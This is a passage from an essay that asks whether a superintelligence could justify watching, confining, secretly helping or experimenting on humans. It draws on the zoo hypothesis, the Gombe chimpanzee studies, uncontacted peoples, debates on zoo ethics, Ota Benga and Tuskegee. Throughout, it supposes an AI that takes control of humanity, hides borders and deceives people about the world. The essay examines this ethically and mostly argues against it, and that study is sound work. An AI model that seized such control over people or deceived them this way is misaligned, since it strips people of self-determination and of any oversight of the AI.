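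A broken chain doesn't prove that anyone would defect. The older civilisation could still reach the younger one later and force it to comply. Forgan accepts that one very long-lived early civilisation might keep control of the whole galaxy, though he considers this improbable. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes another defence, from the physicist Amri Wandel. If aliens care only about technological societies, they would have needed to hide from us for a few thousand years at most, perhaps only a few hundred, which is much easier than hiding for billions. But this doesn't explain why nobody settled on Earth before humans existed.

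*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) avoids the objection by replacing the many civilisations with a network of merged AIs, which would have no rogue members. The network might ignore us because contact would be a poor use of resources. It might also leave us alone in the hope that we would develop an AI whose algorithms were different enough from its own to be worth having.

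Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) conclude that either the zoo hypothesis is true or technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in our galaxy. Crawford now leans towards the second explanation, because he sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules. He also suggests searching lunar soil for tiny fragments of strange alloys, which could reveal aliens who had quarantined Earth. Any species that mined asteroids would produce vast amounts of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. The aliens might be unable to keep these specks from drifting in.

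A superintelligence that had defeated or absorbed its rivals could leave humans alone without anyone else's agreement, as long as it kept to that policy while modifying itself.

### Bananas at Gombe

Watchers who mean to leave their subjects alone can still change them. When Jane Goodall began to study wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, in 1960, they ran away from her. She and her colleagues later put out bananas, which brought the animals close enough to observe every day. According to her account, quoted in Scientific American's *Quitting the hominid fight club*, the males seldom fought over the bananas at first, but the chimpanzees began to move in large groups more often, and the adult males fought far more than before.

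Between 1974 and 1977, chimpanzees at Gombe killed members of a neighbouring community in what became known as the Four-Year War. The killings made the banana feeding important to a larger argument about whether killing comes naturally to chimpanzees and perhaps to humans. In 1991 the anthropologist Margaret Power argued that restricted feeding had frustrated the animals and fundamentally changed their behaviour. She attributed the killings to it, along with male dominance, territorial behaviour and the hunting of monkeys.

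In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) compared 18 chimpanzee communities that researchers had watched for a total of 426 years. They counted 152 killings, of which researchers had seen 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. They tested whether the rate of killing rose with feeding and other human disturbance, or with features of the communities. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model based on human impact. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees and there was little disturbance. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

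Brian Ferguson replied in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* that four of the seven communities marked as fed were towards the high end of the range for killing. He also thought the measures of disturbance were too crude. Logging, for example, destroyed the chimpanzees' food in some forests, but at Budongo in Uganda the trees that grew back fed them better. Ferguson argued that anyone explaining the killings should look at what happened at two sites, Gombe and Ngogo, where 59 percent of the killings of grown chimpanzees by other communities took place within ten years.

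Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in a letter that Horgan published in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They accepted that feeding affects behaviour, and cited Richard Wrangham's 1974 finding that Gombe's chimpanzees and baboons were more aggressive in the feeding area than when foraging elsewhere. But chimpanzees had killed at seven of the eight sites where people did not feed them, and the killings at Gombe continued long after banana feeding ended in 2000. A later study of Ngogo, *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, supports their view that killing can benefit the attackers. After the chimpanzees there killed many of their neighbours and took over land, the females had more young and more of the infants survived.

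The evidence from unfed communities is enough to reject Power's claim that feeding created the violence. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of feeding, because researchers had fed chimpanzees at only two of the sites, and the result changes somewhat when the analysis includes suspected killings. Nobody can find out how the Gombe chimpanzees would have behaved in the 1970s without the bananas. Goodall's successors could compare Gombe with other sites, but a superintelligence would start with only one human civilisation.

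Unlike Goodall, a superintelligence wouldn't have to win its subjects' trust, because it could watch them secretly through satellites, phones and cameras too small to notice. People would then behave as they would have anyway, but they would have no chance to object.

### Watching people who never find out

Most people would say that a man who spies on his neighbour through a hole in the wall wrongs her even if she never finds out. Explaining why is harder, because she feels no distress and changes nothing about her life. If only experiences can be bad for someone, he may have done her no harm. The usual answer is that he has taken a decision that belonged to her, about who sees her and when, and she has lost that control whether or not she knows it.

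In *Television Wildlife Documentaries and Animals' Right to Privacy* (2010), the media scholar Brett Mills objects to film-makers putting hidden cameras in burrows and nests. Documentary-makers normally ask people before filming them in private. Animals can't give consent, but many go out of sight, and Mills argues that film-makers treat this as a technical obstacle when it might be a reason not to film.

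The philosopher Angie Pepper goes further in *Glass Panels and Peepholes* (2020). She starts from the view that privacy gives people the control over how they present themselves that they need to have different kinds of relationship. You can present yourself one way to your doctor and another to your children only if neither sees everything. Pepper argues that many animals have the same interest in privacy. A low-ranking male chimpanzee, for instance, may hide his courtship from a dominant male, and scrub jays often return alone to move food that another jay saw them hide. She concludes that these animals have a right to privacy against us, and that we can violate it even when they don't know we are watching.

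One might object that the jay is hiding its food from other jays, which learn nothing from a camera in a tree, so the jay's relationships stay as they were. This seems right if nobody ever uses the pictures. It is less convincing when the watcher has power over the watched, because what the watcher learns can then affect how they live. A park manager might use hidden cameras to decide which animals to cull, for example, and a keeper would always have that kind of power over the humans it kept.

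Secrecy is also harder to excuse when those being watched could understand that they were. A biologist can't explain a camera to a jay, but a superintelligence could tell humans it was watching them and ask whether they minded. If it chose not to, it would be deceiving them about their situation. They might make plans, keep secrets and confess to priests on the assumption that nobody else was listening.

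Telling humans that a superintelligence was watching them would let them object, but it would do a different kind of damage from watching in secret. People who think they may be watched often become more careful about what they say and do, even if the watcher never acts on any of it. Humans would have to live with knowing they were never alone, and the change in their behavior would spoil the study. The superintelligence could avoid the harms of both secrecy and disclosure only by not watching.

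Some people have tried to find out whether aliens are already watching us. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes a website that invited any such observers to get in touch, by email for example. If nobody writes, this tells us little, since observers who wanted to stay hidden wouldn't reply.

### Peoples who refuse contact

Humans already watch other humans who live apart from them. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries. Brazil has 124 of them, and 95 percent of the total live in the Amazon. The report includes photographs of some of them taken from Brazilian government aircraft on monitoring flights.

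"Uncontacted" peoples know that outsiders exist, and many have been avoiding them since earlier encounters went badly. Unlike the humans in Ball's zoo, who have never had the chance to refuse, they block paths with crossed spears, set traps and sometimes attack.

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil's government sought out uncontacted peoples. Its agents left metal tools and other gifts in the forest, made friends with those who took them and tried to settle them near government posts. Influenza, measles and other infections repeatedly followed, killing large numbers of people who had never been exposed to them. The Panará, whose land lay in the path of a new road, accepted contact in 1973, and their population fell from several hundred to 79 by 1975. Survival International says that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

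Sydney Possuelo, a government agent who had led expeditions to contact isolated groups, came to think that these expeditions did more harm than good. In 1987 he helped persuade FUNAI, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, to reverse its policy. Its agents would locate isolated groups, try to keep everyone else off their land, and make contact only if a group was in serious danger. Keeping others out means guarding a border, which raises the question of when a refuge becomes confinement.

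India came to a similar policy on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took six Sentinelese to the colonial capital, Port Blair, where the two adults soon died. He sent the four children home with presents. Indian officials began visiting with coconuts in 1967, and in 1991 some islanders came out to take them by hand. The government gave up the visits later in the decade and now forbids anyone to approach. After the 2004 tsunami it sent a helicopter to see whether the islanders had survived, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report* recounts that an American missionary was shot in 2018 after repeatedly trying to make contact.

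The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged the no-contact policy in *Protecting Isolated Tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*. They argued that small isolated populations are unlikely to survive in the long run, since loggers, miners and drug traffickers will reach them regardless of the law. They also doubted that these peoples would choose isolation if they had full information and weren't afraid of being killed. They considered accidental contact the most dangerous kind, because no doctors are present, and recommended that governments plan contact, with interpreters and a medical team who stay for more than a year.

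Survival International replied that the proposal was dangerous. Its director at the time, Stephen Corry, argued that isolated peoples do well where governments protect their land, and that Walker and Hill had given a respectable excuse to people who wanted to open the forest to business. The organisation's 2025 report takes the same position. International law requires a people's free, prior and informed consent to activity on its land, and uncontacted peoples can't give it, so on this view outsiders must keep out.

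The 80 percent death rate comes largely from contacts with little or no medical support, so it doesn't show what would happen under Walker and Hill's plan. In one encouraging case, in June 2014, a few members of an isolated group walked out of the forest near a village on the Envira River in western Brazil and caught a respiratory infection. A government medical team reached them and they recovered. But they were a small group and had come out on their own initiative, apparently after outsiders attacked them.

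Walker and Hill are probably right that protection on paper won't save many of these groups. Survival International estimates that resource extraction threatens 96 percent of them, that logging alone threatens nearly 65 percent, and that almost half could be wiped out within ten years if nothing changes. It is a campaigning organisation, but nobody has made a more thorough survey. These threats are also a problem for planned contact, because a government that can't keep loggers out of a forest may fail to keep doctors there for a year, and starting contact and then abandoning it would be the worst outcome.

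A superintelligence could presumably guard a border without fail, and it would carry no human diseases. That would remove most of the practical reasons to avoid contact, and the superintelligence would have to decide whether people's right to run their own lives was enough reason to stay away.

### An epidemic the observer could cure

Suppose a people of 200 live in a valley, unaware of the observer who watches them. A disease arrives that will kill 60 of them, mostly children, and the observer has a cure.

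If the observer is a human doctor with ordinary germs, the visit itself could kill people. If unprepared contact killed 80 percent of the group, 160 people would die to save 60. On deaths alone, the doctor should go only if contact would kill fewer people than the disease. The case is harder if the observer poses no such risk and could even put the cure in the river without ever revealing itself.

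The argument from self-determination is that a people is entitled to decide how it lives and whom it deals with. The observer can't ask these people whether they want its help without revealing that it exists, and they could never return to living without that knowledge. They might abandon their own healers, start to worship the observer, or quarrel over who should speak to it. Survival International puts the principle as "no contact means no consent, and no consent means no contact". Read strictly, this principle rules out the secret cure too, since that would act on their bodies without their agreement.

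The best-known version of the argument from rescue comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we should. This holds even if the child has never heard of us. Wood (2024), in *Superintelligence and ethics*, notes that under many ethical systems, the harm we allow counts as well as the harm we do.

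Wood imagines an anthropologist, Eve, who is studying a remote people when they tell her to give up her own son for their yearly sacrifice of children. He expects that she would stop observing and might call the police. To do so, Eve would have to overrule the elders, who believe the sacrifice is right. Nobody in the valley wants the disease, though. The people there are nursing the sick and trying every remedy they know, which is good evidence that they would accept help if the observer could ask them. Doctors also treat unconscious patients according to what they would likely say if asked.

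This makes the self-determination argument weak against the secret cure. The argument rests on respect for people's choices, and these people have not chosen to die of a disease they are fighting. The case is different for a people that has driven visitors away, as the Sentinelese have, but refusing visitors isn't the same as refusing to recover. The argument also concerns a people as a whole, while the ones who would die for its independence are particular children whom nobody has consulted. The argument is much stronger against open contact, which would change life in the valley for everyone, including those who would never have caught the disease.

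Researchers at Gombe faced a version of this choice in 1966, when polio paralysed several of the chimpanzees. Goodall's team fed them bananas containing vaccine. The disease had probably come from people, which gave the team a further reason to act, since an observer who may have caused an epidemic has a greater duty to help than a bystander does.

The reasons for secretly curing this epidemic apply equally to the next one, and to famine, deaths in childbirth and perhaps war. In the discussion below the Centauri Dreams article, a reader raises a similar problem by imagining tiny aliens living unnoticed inside our bodies and asking when they would stop once they decided to save a life or destroy a tumour. An observer that acted on all of these reasons would be running the valley without anyone's knowledge. It could stay out of politics by treating only diseases that people were already trying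 to cure and leaving their quarrels alone. But the observer would still have chosen that limit, and the people in the valley would not know about it or be able to ask for a different one.

An observer could instead wait for an invitation. Some people have arguably already issued one through a website, but they had no authority to speak for everyone else. Crawford points out that no institution could legitimately answer an alien signal on behalf of the whole planet, and that the United Nations as it stands is too weak and divided to do so. An observer that acted only at humanity's request would first have to decide whose request to accept.

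## Confinement in zoos and reserves

A keeper that wanted to decide where people lived, rather than just watch them, would have to confine them. The philosopher Lori Gruen, in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom someone else confines and controls, and who relies on that person for basic needs. This definition doesn't require pain. A laboratory chimpanzee that falls from its perch after being shot with a tranquilliser dart is suffering, but its keepers could stop darting it and still hold it captive. The humans in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario have food, safety and a varied enclosure, so any objection to their treatment must be to the confinement itself.

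### Jamieson's case against zoos

Dale Jamieson's *Against Zoos*, first published in 1985, is the best-known philosophical argument that zoos should close. It begins with what animals lose in a zoo, where they mostly can't gather their own food, develop their own social orders or behave naturally.

Jamieson argues that this loss creates a moral presumption against zoos on almost any view of animals. If people have duties to animals, they should respect the interests that matter most to the animals unless a more stringent duty conflicts. If people have duties only to one another, they can still agree with Kant that a man's treatment of animals reveals his heart, and judge harshly anyone who takes away an animal's liberty for no good reason. The remaining view is that nothing people do to animals matters morally, which Jamieson dismisses as implausible.

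To overcome the presumption, a zoo must produce an important benefit that nobody could get without keeping animals in zoos. Jamieson considers four candidates:

- Amusement isn't important enough.
- Films and lectures could provide most of the education, and he suggests that empty cages, with a notice explaining why they are empty, might teach visitors more.
- Few zoos do real research, and some of it only improves zoos, which is no reason to have them.
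- Breeding programmes saved Père David's deer, the Mongolian wild horse and the European bison, but special centres far from the public can breed animals better than city zoos can.

He grants that these reasons carry some weight, but he ultimately opposes zoos because captivity often damages animals' health and because zoos teach visitors that humans stand above other species instead of among them.

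Defenders of zoos now rely mainly on conservation and education. Emmerman notes in *Moral Arguments Against Zoos* (2019) that advances in welfare science and changes in public opinion have made entertainment alone an unacceptable reason for keeping animals. *Zoos why a revolution is necessary to justify them* (Mongabay, 2018) accepts zoos only as centres for saving species and teaching the public about them, and expresses doubt that they teach very well. Jamieson cites a 1979 paper by Stephen Kellert, who found that zoo visitors knew much less about animals than hunters or backpackers did, and only slightly more than people with no interest in animals. But these groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what people learn from a visit. Andrew Moss and colleagues questioned visitors to zoos around the world before and after their visits, and reported in 2015 that the share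 who showed some understanding of biodiversity rose from about 70 to 75 percent.

The conservation defence is stronger. Conservationists began returning captive Mongolian wild horses to Mongolia in 1992, and the horses now breed there without keepers, although Jamieson had doubted that the captive animals were still wild horses in more than a thin biological sense. Biologists caught the last wild California condors in 1987, when only 27 birds were left, and more than 300 now live in the wild. In these cases confinement was a stage in the species' recovery, although some individual animals spent their whole lives in cages.

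Another defence of zoos is that they can benefit the animals themselves. According to *Captivity, Liberation, Conservation, the Wild*, a good zoo habitat has value for its inhabitants whether the wild is better or worse. Wild animals often starve or die young, so a well-run zoo may give some of them a more comfortable life.

A superintelligence could justify confining humans as conservation only if they couldn't survive outside its enclosure. Greenblatt describes a machine that moves people into shelters before it boils the oceans. Those people couldn't survive outside, but only because of what the machine was about to do. A zoo that breeds rhinos usually can't stop the poachers who kill them, whereas the machine could remove the danger by changing its plans.

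Even if confinement saved humans from extinction, it might benefit the species more than its members. Jamieson asks whether it is better to confine a few mountain gorillas than to let the species die out, and warns against sacrificing "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla". A breeding population of a few thousand humans would preserve *Homo sapiens*, but the people in it might gain little from that.

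### Whether liberty matters for its own sake

Jamieson's demand for a benefit that only zoos can provide is reasonable if confinement is a serious loss to the animal. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009) that for most animals confinement is not in itself a loss. Liberty benefits them only by bringing something else, such as pleasure or relief from frustration.

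Cochrane thinks humans also have an interest in liberty for its own sake. One of his examples is Truman Burbank, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who has a pleasant life, good friends and a loving wife, but doesn't know that his friends and wife are actors and that a television company controls everything around him. Another is a slave who gets everything she wants because she was raised to want only to serve her master. Most people think both would be better off free, even if the truth made Truman less happy. Cochrane thinks this is because both are autonomous agents, able to form, revise and act on an idea of a good life, and other people have decided how they will live.

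Most animals have desires but, as far as anyone can tell, can't step back and judge them. Cochrane compares a horse bred and trained for show-jumping with a child bred and trained for gymnastics. However kind the trainers are, the child loses the chance to choose another life, a choice the horse could never have made. A pet dog can still pursue food, company and exercise under its owner's control.

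Cochrane also rejects the idea that confinement harms animals simply because it stops them from living naturally. A stag that fights for mates may be a better example of a stag, but if it loses and is painfully wounded, the fight hasn't made its life better. He concludes that most kinds of animal-keeping should be reformed rather than abolished. But as a precaution, he would ban keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, because they may be autonomous.

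Gruen accepts that perhaps no other animal has a conception of the good life, but she denies that autonomy requires one. Animals decide what to do, when to do it and with whom. They save food and tools for later, form and break alliances, and adapt what they learn from one another to their own needs. A keeper that supplies everything an animal needs still takes away this self-direction. In the National Humanities Center's online discussion of her essay, Gruen maintains that even a captive who is happy to have all her needs met would have a better life if she played a major part in meeting them herself. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* also rejects Cochrane's conclusion, arguing that a being needs only the capacity for agency to have such an interest.

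Gruen also thinks captivity can violate an animal's dignity. She quotes Suzanne Cataldi's description of a bear at the Moscow Circus that wore a frilly apron and walked around the ring on its hind legs, pushing a toy pram. The bear may not have minded looking ridiculous, but its trainers had suppressed its natural behavior and replaced it with behavior that amused people.

Evidence about behaviour can't easily settle this disagreement. According to *Incarcerating Animals and Egregious Losses of Freedoms* (2022), cows that have all the grain they can eat still have the urge to forage. This fits Gruen's view, but Cochrane can reply that an unsatisfied urge is a form of frustration, so the cow's interest in foraging is instrumental. To prove him wrong, Gruen would need an animal that was worse off without feeling any frustration, and that animal's behaviour wouldn't show that it was worse off.

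Neither view permits a keeper to confine humans just because they are comfortable. Cochrane's objection to confinement doesn't cover most animals because they can't make and revise plans for their lives, but people do this when they train as nurses, leave the religion they grew up in or emigrate. A superintelligence might make much better plans, but his argument depends on whether the captive has this capacity, not on how it compares with the keeper's. The argument protects small children less, since they aren't yet autonomous and adults may interfere for their good, but a keeper that relied on this would have to let them grow into autonomous adults.

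### Elephants and polar bears

An animal with only an instrumental interest in liberty can still lose a great deal in a zoo. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) studied 786 female elephants that had lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. It compared the African elephants with 1,089 females in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, and the Asian elephants with 2,905 females that worked in the Burmese timber industry. The researchers chose these two groups because they were well provisioned, so good zoos should be able to match them.

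| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, all causes of death | 35.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by people | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity in the Burmese timber industry | 41.7 years |

The median is the age by which half the animals had died, excluding stillbirths and premature births. African elephants had higher death rates in zoos only as adults, but Asian elephants also had higher death rates as infants. A zoo elephant's first pregnancy had a 42 percent chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83 percent in Burma. Asian elephants born in zoos also died younger than imported ones, which had typically arrived at the age of three or four. This suggests that the harm began before birth or in early infancy, and Clubb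 and colleagues suspected stress, obesity or both.

The study used many individual records over a long period, but it couldn't isolate which feature of zoo life shortened lives. It also didn't compare captive Asian elephants with free ones, because the Burmese elephants are captive too. They are harshly tamed at about age four. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that their risk of death rises by 55 percent in males and 66 percent in females between the ages of three and four, while wild elephants at Amboseli show no such peak. Even so, captive-born females in Burma lived about twice as long as those born in zoos. The Asian comparison is therefore evidence against the way zoos kept elephants, but is only weak evidence about the effects of human control in general.

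Zoos have improved since then, and *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* suggests that the 2008 findings may have been one reason. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* describes a newer study that used records of more than 3,000 elephants over six decades. The Zoological Society of London, which runs zoos, led the research and reports that recent survival in zoos was about as good as in Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and in the Burmese timber camps, and sometimes better. The campaign group Born Free objects, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, that the African figures include deaths caused by people and that elephants in Samburu survive less well than comparable populations.

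In the table's Amboseli figures, leaving out deaths caused by people adds 20 years to the median. Including those deaths makes sense when deciding where an elephant would live longest today, but not when studying what captivity does to elephants, because poaching isn't a natural part of being free.

Some species cope with zoos much better than others. *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003) found that carnivores that roam widely in the wild pace more in captivity and lose more of their young. The study used data on infant deaths from over 500 zoos and on pacing from 42, according to CBS News. Captive polar bears lost 65 percent of their infants on average and spent a quarter of their time pacing. Scientific American reports that a polar bear's typical enclosure is about a millionth the size of its smallest home range.

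In later work, Mason and Clubb found that how widely a carnivore species ranges in the wild predicts how much it paces in captivity. Hunting did not predict pacing, although keepers had often assumed that carnivores pace because they can't hunt. Mason and Clubb recommended more space, several dens and more variety from day to day.

These are correlations between species, so they can't show that a particular bear would stop pacing with more room. The 2003 study also didn't compare infant deaths in zoos with those in the wild, and its figures are now old. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances in human longevity* covers polar bears and three other species. Their first-year death rates in zoos fell from 22–51 percent before 1990 to 8–26 percent in 2005–2020.

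A keeper couldn't use this research to work out how much land humans need, since some people never leave their village and others sail around the world. But it might learn that captives can suffer from losing something their keepers hadn't thought important. It would also have to look at more than lifespan. A superintelligence that cured cancer and prevented wars could make captive humans live longer than free humans ever have, but that wouldn't answer Cochrane's point about choosing one's own life.

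### Ota Benga at the Bronx Zoo

People have also put other people in zoos. In September 1906, the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited Ota Benga, a young Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house. Samuel Verner, a former missionary, had brought him to the United States in 1904 for the St Louis World's Fair, which displayed people from many parts of the world. Verner claimed to have rescued Benga from slave traders and to be his friend, but Pamela Newkirk disputes this account in her 2015 book *Spectacle*.

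The zoo's director, William Hornaday, arranged the exhibit with Verner. Madison Grant, the secretary of the society that ran the zoo and later a prominent writer on white racial superiority, supported it. Benga shared a cage with an orangutan, and a sign gave his height and weight and said that he would appear every afternoon that month. Hornaday described it as an educational, ethnological exhibit. *The New York Times* wrote that it was absurd to lament Benga's supposed humiliation, since he was probably enjoying himself as much as he could have in his own country.

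Black Baptist ministers protested at once. One of them, James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, said that Black people were "worthy of being considered human beings, with souls". The ministers also objected that the display promoted Darwin's theory of evolution. The mayor refused to meet them, but Hornaday, under threat of legal action, took Benga out of the cage within days and let him walk around the grounds. Crowds followed him, jeering and poking, and he fought back, once with a knife. At the end of September he left for Gordon's orphanage. He later worked in a tobacco factory in Virginia. He shot himself in 1916, when he had little prospect of getting home.

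The Wildlife Conservation Society, which now runs the zoo, apologised in July 2020, almost 114 years after the exhibit. It condemned the racism of Grant and another of its founders, Henry Fairfield Osborn, and made its records of the episode public.

Gordon objected to what people would conclude about Benga and everyone like him from seeing him on display, so a larger cage and better food wouldn't have answered his complaint. Gruen's argument from dignity is more convincing for Benga than for the circus bear, because Benga could understand why the crowds were laughing. He also had people outside the zoo who could speak for him and threaten to go to court, but humans in a superintelligence's zoo might have nobody.

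### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes what he calls the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future after building machines more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas would have lost control of their future even if people treated every one of them well.

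Mountain gorillas are an example of how well animals can do under human protection. They live in two areas of forest in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 1981, researchers counted about 250 in the larger area, the Virunga volcanoes. Surveys between 2015 and 2018 found 604 there and 459 in and around Bwindi forest in Uganda, for a total of 1,063.

The recovery has required constant work. Rangers follow many of the groups every day and remove snares, and vets treat injured or sick gorillas in the forest. In a 2011 paper, Martha Robbins and colleagues examined four decades of records from the Virungas and found that groups used to people, which received this daily care, grew by about 4 percent a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. Groups that rangers couldn't approach shrank by about 0.7 percent a year. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the groups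 lived in different places and may have faced different risks from poachers. Still, conventional protection, in which guards patrolled the park but left the gorillas alone, doesn't seem to have been enough.

A reserve protects its animals only as long as people support it. Around 1969, Rwanda's government turned a large part of its gorilla park into fields of pyrethrum, a flower used to make insecticide. In 2007, gunmen in Congo shot several members of one gorilla family, apparently to intimidate rangers who were interfering with the illegal charcoal trade. Much of the money for protection comes from tourists, and a foreign visitor to Rwanda pays $1,500 for an hour with the gorillas. The gorillas cannot bargain over any of this, or find another source of income if tourists lose interest.

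Mountain gorillas recovered in the wild, so Jamieson's choice between caging them and losing them proved avoidable. But some of the measures that protected them harmed people. In 1991, when Uganda's government created the national parks at Bwindi and Mgahinga, it evicted the Batwa, who had long lived in those forests. A superintelligence that wanted to protect life on Earth might similarly decide that its reserve would do better without humans.

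### Borders people can see and borders they can't

A mountain gorilla presumably has no idea that it lives in a national park, and a superintelligence might be able to keep humans equally unaware. Suppose it could confine 100,000 people in any of three ways, and would provide for them equally well in each. In an open zoo, they live behind a visible fence. In a large reserve, they know there is a border, but most never need to go near it. In a hidden reserve, they believe that nothing lies beyond the mountains, and bad weather turns back anyone who tries to cross.

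The large reserve has clear advantages over the open zoo. If only one person in a thousand wants to live beyond the border, a reserve of about 100,000 people frustrates the plans of about 100 of them, while a fence around a small enclosure would frustrate nearly everyone inside. Residents of the reserve can also choose their work and run their own towns. But a larger reserve doesn't help those 100 people, and the others may want to leave later. Isolated peoples in the Amazon also live within guarded borders, but those borders are meant to keep outsiders out, and the residents can leave.

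A border imposed by a superintelligence would differ from the confinement almost everyone already experiences on Earth. The philosopher Stephen Blatti, who raised the comparison with Earth in response to Gruen, answered that captivity requires a captor and that the captive could otherwise be free. Gravity keeps people on Earth without anyone having decided to confine them. If a superintelligence forbade humans to leave the solar system, few lives would change soon, but another agent would be imposing a limit that humans might otherwise have overcome by engineering.

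Hiding the border would spare people the distress of knowing about it. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to. The man wakes and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. Locke's point was that he stays willingly but isn't free to leave. The people in the hidden reserve would likewise live there willingly, but only because they didn't know of any alternative.

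The people in the valley would be better off than Truman in one way. His life is bad partly because his relationships are false, since his wife and friends lie to him every day. The people in the valley could have real friends and marriages, because they would be deceived only about the world outside. But the deception would still waste some of their lives. An explorer might spend 20 years on a route that the keeper would never let anyone complete, and an astronomer might spend a career studying a false sky.

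The deception would also have to become more elaborate as people learned more. In his 2001 planetarium hypothesis, the writer Stephen Baxter proposed that aliens might have surrounded us with a simulated universe that looks empty. He estimated that a very advanced civilisation could simulate a world convincing enough for present-day humans, but that no simulation could perfectly fool a culture spread over about 100 light years. A keeper that wanted to preserve the illusion would therefore have a reason to hold back science and exploration long before anyone reached the border. If people knew about the border, they could at least ask the keeper to move it.

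## Experiments on subjects who cannot refuse

A keeper that confined people could also easily experiment on them. They would depend on it for food and safety, they couldn't leave, and if the border were hidden, they might not know they were being studied. Researchers have had this kind of power over both people and animals, and now work under very different rules for each.

### Consent, risk and fair selection

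The rules for human subjects go back to *The Nuremberg Code*, ten points that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The first point requires the subject's voluntary consent. The subject must be free from force, fraud and pressure, and must understand the experiment's purpose, methods and dangers.

Besides having the subjects' consent, an experiment must promise useful results that no other method could provide, and its risk must be in proportion to the importance of the problem. Doctors must not go ahead if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are subjects themselves. They must stop an experiment that turns out to be dangerous, and a subject who can't bear to continue may end it.

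In 1979, a US national commission based similar rules on three principles in *The Belmont Report*. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide for themselves and to protect those who can't. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm, maximize benefits, and minimize risks. Justice requires them to share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so they shouldn't choose subjects just because those people are close at hand or easy to manipulate.

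The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A man who signs a form in a language he can't read has been given the information but doesn't comprehend it. A patient who understands the form but signs because she fears losing her hospital bed isn't acting voluntarily. The commission also said researchers should tell subjects that they can withdraw at any time, a broader right than the one in the Nuremberg Code.

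Infants and people in a coma can't give informed consent, so the commission gave them more protection. Researchers need permission from someone who is likely to understand the subject's situation and can watch the study and take the subject out of it. If subjects object, researchers should respect the objection unless the study offers a treatment that they can't get elsewhere.

### Forty years at Tuskegee

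One of the commission's examples of injustice was a study that the US Public Health Service ran around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors wanted to record what untreated syphilis does to people. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, they enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. They pretended to treat the men for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments.

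In *Racism and Research*, the historian Brandt (1978) used the doctors' letters to show how they kept the study going. They gave most of the men an ineffective mercury ointment and presented a painful, purely diagnostic spinal tap as a special treatment. They offered to pay for burials so that they could perform autopsies. In 1934 they asked local Black doctors not to treat the men. When the army drafted some of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment, the Public Health Service gave the draft board 256 names to exclude from treatment, and the board agreed.

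The doctors had planned to finish in six months. In 1950 one of them wrote that they had shortened the men's lives, but the study went on for another 22 years. By the end, at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of syphilis.

The Public Health Service regarded the project as a "study in nature". It expected that poor Black men in the county would never get treatment, so it saw its doctors as only observing what would have happened anyway. Brandt rejects this because the doctors had already changed the men's situation by diagnosing them. The men had also come forward because they wanted treatment, so the doctors helped bring about the lack of treatment they had predicted.

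In its *Report on Charge I* (1973), the official Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel found no evidence of informed consent and judged the study unethical from the start. The panel's members thought the men should have had penicillin by 1953 at the latest, but that before penicillin, a well-designed study of men who understood the risks might have been acceptable. Brandt considers this too lenient. According to a leading 1933 textbook, the risk of progression, relapse or death was 25–30 percent without the treatments of the time and about 5 percent with them.

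The science was also poor. The panel found no written plan. Many of the "untreated" men had received some treatment elsewhere, and the researchers moved men from the healthy group to the syphilis group if they caught the disease. A superintelligence could design a much better study, but that wouldn't have given the men a choice.

In February 1969, a committee spent three hours and ten minutes considering whether to end the Tuskegee syphilis study, and most of its members wanted to continue. One argued that there would never be another study like it. In 1970, an official wrote that nothing the doctors learned would prevent or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but he still recommended going on. The government ended the study only after the Associated Press reported on it in 1972.

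### What the rules for animals permit

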